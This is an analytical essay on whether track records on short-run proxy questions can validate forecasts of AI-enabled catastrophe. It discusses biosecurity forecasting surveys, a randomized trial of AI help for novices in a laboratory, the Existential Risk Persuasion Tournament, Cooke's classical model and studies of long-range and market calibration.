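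But disqualifying evaluators for doing badly on the proxy questions treats every failure as equally serious. Suppose the capability has a true 50% chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 1% chance of leading to catastrophe, so the chance of catastrophe is 0.5%. An evaluator that forecasts 25% and 1% will do badly on the proxy questions, but its forecast of catastrophe will be only half what it should be. An evaluator that forecasts 50% and 10% will do as well as possible on the proxy questions, but its forecast of catastrophe will be ten times too high. It would be a mistake to disqualify the first evaluator and keep the second.

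The direction of an evaluator's errors also matters. If the true chance of a capability is 50%, overestimating it can at most double the forecast of catastrophe, but an estimate of 2% makes that forecast 25 times too low. A record of underestimating capabilities is therefore a stronger reason to reject an evaluator's reassurance than a record of overestimating them is to reject a warning.

The asymmetry also depends on what the evaluator claims. If a "safe" verdict depends on the model lacking a capability, a history of overlooking hidden capabilities directly undermines the verdict, whatever the value of *r*. A good record can also provide reassurance in this case. A catastrophe that requires the capability can't be more likely than the capability, so a trustworthy 1% forecast for the capability limits the risk to 1%, even if nobody knows the link. But checking that an evaluator's 1% forecasts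 are trustworthy takes a very long record, and the limit becomes useless as models improve. Once the chance of the capability reaches 90%, the reassurance has to come from the link estimate, which the record has not tested.

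## Two biology studies that asked about capabilities and catastrophe together

Two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute are the closest thing to a trial of the proposal. In both, the same people forecast what AI would be able to do and the chance of an outbreak with mass deaths. Results soon showed how accurate the capability forecasts were, but the outbreak forecasts can't be scored yet. In the first study, most participants predicted that AI would not succeed on a virology test until 2030 or later, but it did so within months. In the second, most expected AI to help novices in a laboratory far more than it did.

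### A virology test that AI passed years early

In the first study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in geopolitical tournaments. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again for thirteen scenarios in which AI had reached a stated level of ability, such as a particular evaluation result in the first quarter of 2026.

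The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The generalists gave similar answers. The two figures are consistent only if early success was unlikely, because a 1.5% risk in that case and 0.3% overall imply at most a 20% chance of it. (Medians across a group don't have to obey this rule exactly, but each person's estimates do.)

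Most respondents expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that helped with the comparison, reports in its post *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that o3 also outscored 94% of individual virologists on questions matched to their expertise. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had already beaten the median virologist. Respondents had therefore probably misjudged what existing models could do as well as how fast AI would improve. An evaluator with access to those models could have corrected the first mistake by running the test.

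*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* explains that the institute compared models with virologists because the forecasts had shown how much risk the experts attached to the result. Organisers could copy this by asking for conditional forecasts first, seeing which results would change people's minds most, and then paying for those measurements.

The experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, slightly less than the 1.5% they gave if AI scored well on a written test. This is puzzling, because the practical ability ought to be much more alarming. Perhaps they assumed that a model with such a score would also give novices the practical ability, or they took any early success as a sign that AI in general was advancing quickly.

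Safeguards changed their estimates about as much as capabilities did. In the influenza scenario, their median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if developers kept their models closed and protected them against jailbreaks (tricks for bypassing a model's safeguards), and if companies that make synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. A record of predicting test scores does not show whether an evaluator can judge such measures.

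### A trial with 153 novices

The second study tested whether AI models give practical help with laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models included o3 and had no safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Participants worked without human guidance, and the scientists who judged their results did not know which group each participant was in. The study mainly measured the share of each group that completed three core tasks, which together represented the work of making a virus.

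*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without it. A difference this small could easily arise by chance.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results after it had begun but before the results were known. The table gives the median forecasts, along with the success rates Active Site assumed when it decided how many people to recruit.

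| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Active Site had consulted experts and run pilot tests, but its own assumption was further from the actual result than the median forecaster's. That assumption is the nearest thing in either study to an AI evaluator's forecast of its own results.

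Chance probably doesn't explain the forecasting misses for the AI group. If the true success rate had been the superforecasters' 16%, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been less than 1%. Chance could explain the error for the other group, since a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time.

It is less certain that superforecasters are better than virologists at this. None of the institute's four statistical comparisons between groups reached the usual 5% significance threshold. The closest (*p* = 0.065) compared the virologists' forecasts for the AI group with everyone else's. When the institute repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the three groups kept the same order more than 75% of the time, which is suggestive, but a larger sample could give a different order.

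The ranking also depends on what counts as a good forecast. The virologists were furthest from the actual success rates, but the ratio between their two medians was the closest to the trial's. A regulator who wants to know how much AI adds might care more about that ratio than about how many novices succeed without AI. (The ratio of two medians can differ from the typical person's ratio, so scoring this properly would require the individual forecasts.)

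The trial itself measured the ratio imprecisely, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62 that includes every ratio in the table. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. If a forecaster had thought a doubling and no effect equally likely before the trial, then with a 5% false-alarm rate, the failure to find an effect should have lowered their probability of a doubling only from 50% to about 40%.

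AI looks slightly more helpful when the tasks are scored separately. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks in the trial, counting a warm-up and an extension. Hong and colleagues pooled all five and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result. But an effect much larger than 2.62 seems unlikely for the average novice using mid-2025 models.

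### Whether the best forecasters saw less danger

The Forecasting Research Institute then compared accuracy on the trial with estimates of catastrophe. It scored everyone on twelve questions with known outcomes, using a rule for quantile forecasts that rewards both accuracy and precision. The top fifth consisted of 15 people, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts.

The catastrophe was a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.18% in the top fifth and 0.3% in the whole sample. That gap is small compared with the disagreement within each group. The middle half of estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1% in the whole sample and from 0.01% to 0.725% in the top fifth. The institute says it chose the top fifth arbitrarily, though it tried other cutoffs.

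Even a larger gap would have been hard to interpret, because the twelve questions mostly depend on one belief and can't separate good judgment from happening to hold the belief that turned out right. People who believe that laboratory work is very difficult for novices will forecast low success rates and probably a low risk of an outbreak too. They scored well because the success rates turned out low. If a quarter of the AI group had succeeded, people with the opposite belief would have been in the top fifth, perhaps with higher estimates of the outbreak risk.

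A better comparison would include only superforecasters, because they made up two thirds of the top fifth but only 39% of the sample. If accurate superforecasters gave the same outbreak risk as inaccurate ones, the gap would reflect the higher share of superforecasters in the top fifth rather than accuracy. But with ten superforecasters in the top fifth, only a very large difference would be detectable.

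### How far the results changed anyone's mind

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 most accurate forecasters, six lowered their estimate, eight left it unchanged and one raised it, and the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

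These are modest changes for a group that had mostly overestimated AI's help. The forecasters lowered their estimates of what novices could do by much more than their estimates of the outbreak risk. That is reasonable if they thought an attack by AI-assisted novices was only a small part of the risk. An accident at a professional laboratory, for example, would also count as a human-caused outbreak, and the trial provides little evidence about the risk of one.

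Forecasts also became much more similar in the second survey. The institute suggests that the trial's results and the other forecasts both contributed. Forecasters received both together, so nobody can tell how much of the agreement came from the evidence and how much from people moving towards the group. Organisers could separate these effects by showing a random half of the forecasters only the trial's results.

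The institute also asked how the results of a repeat trial in 2026 would change estimates of the outbreak risk. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, the median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. These link estimates are conditional on results that someone could obtain by repeating the trial. The 1.3% figure is close to the 1.25% that experts in the earlier survey gave for a similar scenario. This agreement shows that the view is fairly stable, but both groups could be wrong.

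The two studies also allow a rough check on whether people update as they say they will. The experts in the first survey said that an AI success on the virology test would raise the risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. The second survey took place after o3's success and used a slightly broader definition of the catastrophe, yet the median was again 0.3%. The two panels had different members, so this doesn't show that any individual failed to update. But it is a reason to doubt forecasters who say that a result would greatly change their estimates, and organisers could test this properly by surveying the original 68 respondents again.

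### Opposite errors

Experts underestimated AI on a test in the first study and overestimated it in a laboratory in the second. A record built from the first study alone would therefore have favoured people who expect rapid progress, while one built from the second alone would have favoured people who doubt that AI is much use. Superforecasters gave the lowest forecasts in the second study and came closest to the actual success rates, but in the first study, generalists like them had forecast as late a date for the virology result as the experts had.

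Opposite errors can also cancel out. Suppose one evaluator gives AI a 10% chance of passing a test this year and a 50% chance of substantially helping novices if it passes. Another gives 90% and 5%. If AI can't help without passing, they give it a 5% and a 4.5% chance of helping. One evaluator would score far better than the other on the test forecast, even though they would score almost the same on whether AI helps novices.

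Scoring forecasts of test results separately from forecasts of practical help would reveal both errors. Organisers should also make the second forecast conditional by asking, "If a model beats the top virology team, what share of novices will succeed with its help?" The Active Site trial came close to measuring this share for o3, although participants could use other models too.

Forecasts about physical work may need to be scored separately from forecasts about work done on computers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study of biology tasks done entirely on computers, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. A forecaster who had learned from the Active Site trial to expect little from AI might have badly underestimated that result.

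### Whether the trial understated AI's help

Participants may not have got the best out of the models. Four in ten of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse, although this might have helped them find mistakes. They had only four hours of training in using AI and weren't allowed to study outside the sessions. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, adds in a post for METR that outside developers may take months to build tools that make a model more useful. However, people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at the one task where the researchers could check this.

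Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be for an attacker. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work, and participants did not have to combine the steps into a complete project. Righetti concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effect. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their trial as an estimate of the worst case.

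The models' mistakes now look like part of the explanation. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) used chat transcripts and participants' notes to reconstruct what had gone wrong. They found that the models of mid-2025 often gave wrong advice that 2026 models no longer give, and that the older models coped worse with badly written prompts. They expect that future trials could find more uplift.

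This reanalysis doesn't change the trial's result, but it makes an accurate forecast of that result weaker evidence of a forecaster's skill. Some forecasters may have predicted low success because they thought novices lack hands-on skill, which changes slowly. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, they were right partly for the wrong reason, and the same reasoning could fail with a newer model. Asking forecasters for a short explanation, or for a prediction of where participants will get stuck, would help identify such cases.

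### The price and pace of answers

The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR. That is more than the estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test but less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Developers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but Righetti says models now beat most biology benchmarks within months. After that, he says, a benchmark can no longer show that a model is safe. He considers staff a bigger obstacle than money because the trial took four people more than a year.

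Righetti proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year, alongside the faster tests that developers run before each release. This would work only if the developer can tighten a model's safeguards when a later trial finds a problem. It would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't take them back.

Two trials a year would cost about $3.8 million at the same price, and would give forecasters questions closer to the catastrophe than any test score. But if each trial resolved twelve questions with a correlation of 0.5 between them, a year's trials would provide less information than four independent questions. Collecting the 28 needed to distinguish even a very good forecaster from one who always says 50% would take more than seven years, and the models would have changed many times by then.

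Larger trials would make each answer more reliable. With success rates this low, detecting a doubling of the odds 80% of the time would take a little over 300 people per group, about four times as many as Active Site had. A cheaper option is to ask forecasters about intermediate steps. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that success rates on these steps are closer to 50%, which makes differences easier to detect. The AI group did better on 16 of 17 steps. However, results on these steps are less direct evidence about whether someone could finish the whole job.

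Developers are running smaller studies in the meantime. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan with help from either the company's Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and the company's laboratory trials are still at an early stage. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the sample was small and included a significant outlier, so a forecaster who had predicted a modest effect shouldn't lose much credit.

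Active Site has said it will repeat its trial, and a mentor's project description in *Active Site*, a page from the research training programme MATS, mentions a new 2026 study of novices. No results appear to be public yet, but they can be compared with existing forecasts once they are. After seeing the 2025 results, the median forecaster expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 ran from 6% to 7.5%, a range barely wider than the 1.3 percentage points that one extra success adds in a group of 77 people. A result near 25% would show that most forecasters had put too much weight on one trial. The institute could then ask the same people for the outbreak risk again and see whether they really raise it to 0.7%.

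## What other studies show about accuracy on short-run and long-run questions

The biology studies compared people's accuracy with their beliefs about catastrophe in a single field. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made the same comparison across AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Between June and October 2022, 169 people answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about 2100. The participants were superforecasters and experts in subjects related to the risks. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, because they also wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds.

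The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's forecasts.

### How the tournament's forecasts have done so far

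Thirty-eight of the questions had resolved by mid-2025. Four of them concerned AI milestones, and both groups had given low probabilities to what happened, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
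| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

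The experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did in both fields, so they were less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate, which may help explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly from the 50th percentile to the 57th. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile of the participants.

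Simple algorithms were harder to beat than the public was. Individual participants did no better than a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The institute points out that many questions suited these rules because they concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

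### Why the missing correlation is easy to misread

The institute then divided participants into quarters by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The tournament measured only whether people who were accurate on short-run questions gave higher or lower estimates of catastrophe than people who were inaccurate. Its results don't show whether short-run accuracy carries over to the long-run questions, because nobody knows the answers to those.

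Suppose the best possible estimate of some risk is 3%. If accurate forecasters all say between 2% and 4%, while inaccurate ones say anything from 0.1% to 50% with a median of 3%, accuracy has carried over very well, but the correlation between accuracy and the size of the estimate could still be zero. It could also be zero if both groups were equally scattered and accuracy had not carried over at all.

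The spread of estimates would help to tell these cases apart. If short-run accuracy carries over strongly, the most accurate forecasters should be close to the right answer and therefore close to each other. Organisers can check this without waiting for 2100. Agreement wouldn't prove the forecasters right, since they may share a mistake, but wide disagreement means many of them must be badly wrong. In the second biology study, the middle half of the most accurate fifth gave outbreak risks that differed by a factor of more than 70, which is discouraging.

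The tournament result undercuts the argument, which either side of the AI debate might make, that the people with the best records agree with it. But the tournament could have missed a weak tendency for more accurate people to favor one side. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance, and luck in the accuracy scores would make any real correlation look smaller than it is.

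In the tournament, Karger and colleagues also found that strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not particularly extreme short-range ones. They attribute this to people searching more freely for evidence that confirms their views when they are less likely to be embarrassed by the result. If that is right, evaluators will be less careful on target questions than on the proxy questions on which their record is based.

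The pattern also has a more innocent explanation, since someone can expect ordinary benchmark scores next year and still have carefully considered reasons for a high link estimate. The superforecasters who gave very low long-range estimates also faced just as little risk of embarrassment.

### What the 2030 questions could add

The next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the superforecasters' log score will be 4.6 and the experts' 2.4, where lower is better. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will score better by less than 0.1. The question is also a rather fragile test because it depends on one person's opinion.

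Other questions concern events more like those in the target questions, such as international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths and nuclear weapons causing significant casualties. Both groups expected about two such health emergencies by 2030. Most of the catastrophe forecasts for 2030 were very low, so if no catastrophe occurs, the results will barely distinguish between forecasters.

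The most useful comparison will be between accuracy on the 2024 questions and accuracy on the 2030 questions. If the same people do well on both, short-run skill lasts at least eight years. If their advantage disappears by 2030, it would be hard to believe that it returns by 2100. The organisers should make this comparison with and without the AI questions, since a single belief about the pace of AI could produce good scores on both sets.

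### Cooke's classical model

Organisations that need expert judgment about dangerous technologies and natural hazards have for decades given more weight to experts with better records. The mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues first proposed the best-established method, the classical model, in 1988. Scientists used it during the eruption that began on the Caribbean island of Montserrat in 1995, and others have used it in public health, aviation and banking.

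Experts first answer seed questions, which serve as proxy questions and ask for quantities in their field that the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives three figures, judging that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below the first, a 50% chance of falling below the second and a 95% chance of falling below the third. The figures divide the possible answers into four ranges. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values, from lowest range to highest.

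The calibration score measures how plausible the expert's actual results would be if the expert were well calibrated. Let *N* be the number of seed questions, *p*ᵢ the expected share of answers in part *i*, and *s*ᵢ the actual share. Then

$$\text{calibration}=P\!\left(\chi^2_3\ \ge\ 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4}s_i\ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}\right)$$

where χ²₃ is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is 1 if the shares match exactly and approaches zero as they diverge. Unlike the Brier and log scores, a higher score is better.

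The information score rewards narrow ranges. The organisers choose a scale for each question that covers all the experts' figures and the true value, with some margin. If part *i* takes up a share *r*ᵢ of that scale, the expert's information on the question is

$$\text{information}=\sum_{i=1}^{4}p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

and the organisers average this over all the questions. They multiply calibration by information, give zero weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff, and rescale the remaining products so that they add up to 100%.

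Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100. On every question, all three give 50 as their middle figure, but A's 90% range runs from 20 to 80, B's from 40 to 60, and C's from 45 to 55. For each expert, the correct answers outside the range are split equally above and below it, and those inside are split equally on either side of 50. The cutoff is 0.05.

| Expert | Answers outside the 90% range | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
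|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 62% |
| B | 4 of 10 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.12 | 38% |
| C | 6 of 10 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0% |

C gives the narrowest ranges but is so overconfident that the method gives C no weight. The experts then answer a target question, such as how many people AI-assisted attacks will harm next year. If A, B and C give a 20%, 5% and 1% chance of more than 10,000 victims, the weighted forecast is about 14%, compared with about 9% for a simple average.

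With ten questions, luck can change the results a lot. If one of B's four misses had landed just inside the range, B's calibration would have tripled to 0.31 and its weight would have risen from 38% to 66%.

In *Comments* (2008), an influential critique, Clemen asks whether the weights encourage experts to be honest about each question. Because calibration depends on the whole set of answers, an expert can sometimes gain by deliberately getting one wrong. An expert whose ranges contain all 20 true values, ten on each side of the middle figure, has a calibration score of 0.24, because two of the values should have fallen outside. By deliberately missing one on each side, the expert could raise the score to 1. A rule that grades each forecast separately seems safer for AI evaluators, who would have commercial reasons to game their scores.

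### Whether the weights work on new questions

Clemen also asked how well the method does on questions not used to set the weights. The organisers usually choose the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions, so it should do well on those. Cooke (2008) called performance on other questions the most important issue Clemen raised, and described Clemen as believing that performance weights and equal weights do not differ significantly there.

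The evidence came from a database of 45 studies, described in *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008). Researchers removed one seed question at a time, weighted the experts by their performance on the rest, and scored the combined forecast on the removed question. In *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, Lin and Cheng (2009) did this for 40 studies and found no significant difference between performance weights and equal weights.

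Removing one question at a time can bias the test against performance weights, though. For example, one expert might always give a coin an 80% chance of heads while another always gives it 20%. If the coin lands heads ten times and tails ten times, they are equally good. But removing one head makes the first expert look worse, so weights based on likelihood fall to 20% for that expert and rise to 80% for the other, and the combined forecast gives the removed head a 32% chance. Removing a tail reverses the weights, so the weighted forecast gives a 32% chance to whichever outcome was removed, while an equal average would have given 50%.

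Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, used larger test sets. They took 33 professional studies from 2006 to early 2015, set the weights on 80% of the seed questions in each, and tested them on the other 20%. They averaged the results over all possible splits, of which there are 45 for a study with ten seed questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur with a probability of about 0.001. On the questions used to set the weights, performance weights won in 32 of the 33 studies, so testing on new questions removed some of the apparent advantage but not most of it.

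On the new questions, the calibration score of the performance-weighted forecasts was about 75% of the equal-weighted score, but their information was about double. They scored better overall because their narrower ranges more than made up for the worse calibration. That is a good trade for an engineer who needs a usable estimate, but a regulator who worries about rare disasters may prefer the wider range, because a narrow range that misses a disaster does more harm than a range that is too wide.

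Hanea, McBride and colleagues note in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that specialists have continued to argue about this. Recent results from AI systems give some support to choosing forecasters selectively. In the summer 2026 Metaculus contest, a team of the ten best systems almost matched the professional forecasters, but Wilson reports that a team of all 274 systems trailed the professionals by about 12 points per question.

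None of these results comes from forecasts of a catastrophe. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, explains that researchers compare experts' performance on some seed questions with their performance on others because the target quantities mostly can't be observed in time. So the studies show that experts who do well on some questions in their field tend to deserve more weight on similar questions, often answered on the same day. The equivalent for AI evaluators would be a regulator using the accuracy of their forecasts for half of a set of retests to weight their forecasts for the other half.

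### Forecasts made decades ahead

Measuring how skill lasts over time requires old forecasts, which Tetlock had. In 2023, he and his co-authors published *Long range subjective probability*, which analyses forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about events over the following 5, 10 and 25 years.

The study avoids questions that nobody could answer, such as who will be the American president in 25 years. It also tries to avoid questions that are too easy, such as whether Pakistan was more likely than Ireland to build nuclear weapons. Its questions are about the total risk, over a period, that national borders will change or nuclear weapons will spread, both of which happen rarely. An expert who can't say when a country will build a bomb may still know that it is much more likely than its neighbour to build one at some point.

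On short-run questions, specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. Accuracy also fell faster on border changes as forecasts looked further ahead.

This is probably the most encouraging evidence for scoring evaluators, because it suggests that short-run results can show which subjects are worth forecasting further ahead. If AI evaluators beat generalists on six-month questions about hacking but not about biology, a regulator would have some reason to give more weight to their longer-range views on hacking. But the pattern rests on only two topics, border changes and bomb-building, and other differences between them could explain it. Building a bomb takes years of work that specialists can follow, whereas the Soviet Union broke up quickly, and an AI catastrophe might be more like the Soviet collapse. The study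 also compared kinds of expert and kinds of question, so it doesn't show that an individual with a good five-year record will have a good 25-year record.

### A million forecasts in twelve domains

The million-forecast study that Tabarrok quotes, which found good calibration overall, appeared in *PNAS* in October 2026. The psychologist Michael Gilead and colleagues at Tel Aviv University took the forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. The forecasts covered twelve domains over ten years, with horizons from a few hours to several years.

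*The knowability of the future*, which appears to be the study's preprint, emphasises that calibration emerges early, when information is scarce. A NEWSru.co.il report, *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), adds that calibration is already visible after the first quarter of a contract's life. Forecasts become more accurate as the event approaches mainly because people get better at separating events that will happen from events that won't.

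The report also found that the platforms overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those involving elections. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) studied 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket and likewise found that calibration depends on the domain, the time remaining and the combination of the two. A forecaster's good calibration on elections next month is therefore a poor guide to their calibration on wars next year.

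The technology bias seems to conflict with the record on AI, where most forecasts have been too low. Alexander gives a recent example: in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. The tournament results suggest how both patterns can exist at once, since its participants overestimated climate technology and underestimated AI. An evaluator who learned from the million forecasts to lower every technology forecast would have made the AI ones worse. (Alexander notes that some experts doubt that AI is really an exception.)

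The platforms' questions have to resolve, so the data can't show whether crowds are well calibrated about human extinction. The study also measures the calibration of crowds, so it doesn't track individuals from one kind of question to another.

### When steep growth stops

Besides the measles outbreaks described earlier, Merrill and colleagues tested AI models on simulated epidemics in which steep growth suddenly stops. Models with greater general capability tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.62). In a control series with steady growth and the same kind of drop, they tended to be more accurate (+0.61). The negative correlation also appeared in three sets of real data: COVID-19 cases (−0.54), American house prices before the 2008 crisis (−0.67), and hyperinflation (−0.59). It did not appear for influenza, which rose less steeply.

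Telling the models what they were forecasting sometimes fixed the problem. For COVID-19 cases, naming the country changed the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. The same kind of help made no difference for hyperinflation, although the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks.

Whether more capable models appeared more or less accurate depended on the scoring rule. Suppose two models each give a 90% chance that an epidemic will exceed 1,000 cases, but one puts its 90th percentile at 5,000 cases and the other at 500,000. Their Brier scores on the 1,000-case question are identical. But if the result is 2,000 cases, the quantile penalty described earlier is 300 for the first model and 49,800 for the second. In the earlier strategy-game data, the correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.45 by the Brier score and −0.42 by the CRPS at long range. When the researchers calculated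 Brier scores from the same full distributions, the correlation was still positive, so the format of the questions doesn't explain the difference.

An organiser who chooses AI evaluators by their Brier scores on single thresholds might therefore pick the ones with the worst long-range distributions. Merrill and colleagues recommend scoring the whole distribution, or several thresholds in its upper part.

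Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because the growth was known to have stopped, so those results can't show how often models fail this way in practice. The measles data avoid this problem, and the effect there was smaller. The error also goes in one direction. The capable models' high upper estimates were closer to the truth in the worst outbreaks but made their forecasts worse in the many ordinary seasons. If a regulator cares mainly about the worst outbreaks, some of what the CRPS penalizes might be acceptable caution, although an estimate seven million times too high is still useless.

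### How close these studies come to catastrophe

The table ranks the studies by how closely their target questions resemble a catastrophic-risk question that will not resolve in time.

| Rank | Study | Target | Longest horizon | Is accuracy on the target known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Persuasion tournament | Human extinction and other catastrophes | 2100 | No |
| 2 | Tetlock's long-range forecasts | Spread of nuclear weapons, border changes | 25 years | Yes |
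| 3 | AI models and steep growth | Epidemics, hyperinflation, house prices | Four years | Yes |
| 4 | Cooke's classical model | Other seed questions in the same field | Usually none | Yes |
| 5 | *PNAS* study | Ordinary events in twelve domains | Several years | Yes |

The tournament comes first because its long-run questions are the target questions, but they haven't resolved, so we don't yet know who was right. Tetlock's study comes next because it covers the spread of nuclear weapons, which is rare, dangerous and slow to resolve. The study of AI models involves real disasters, though over shorter periods and without human forecasters. Cooke's seed questions are usually about ordinary quantities, but organisers choose them to resemble a serious target, so they rank ahead of a general collection of questions about elections, prices and product launches.

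A regulator who wanted direct evidence that a good record on one set of questions predicts accuracy on another would rank the studies differently. Cooke's method would come first, since the 33 studies test exactly that, and the tournament would come last until 2030. No study does well on both counts. A study could come closer by giving AI evaluators questions like Tetlock's, about rare and dangerous events over five or ten years. For example, it could ask whether each country's power grid will suffer an AI-assisted attack that cuts off more than a million people. Most answers would be "no", but as with questions about nuclear weapons, evaluators could show skill by ranking the countries correctly.
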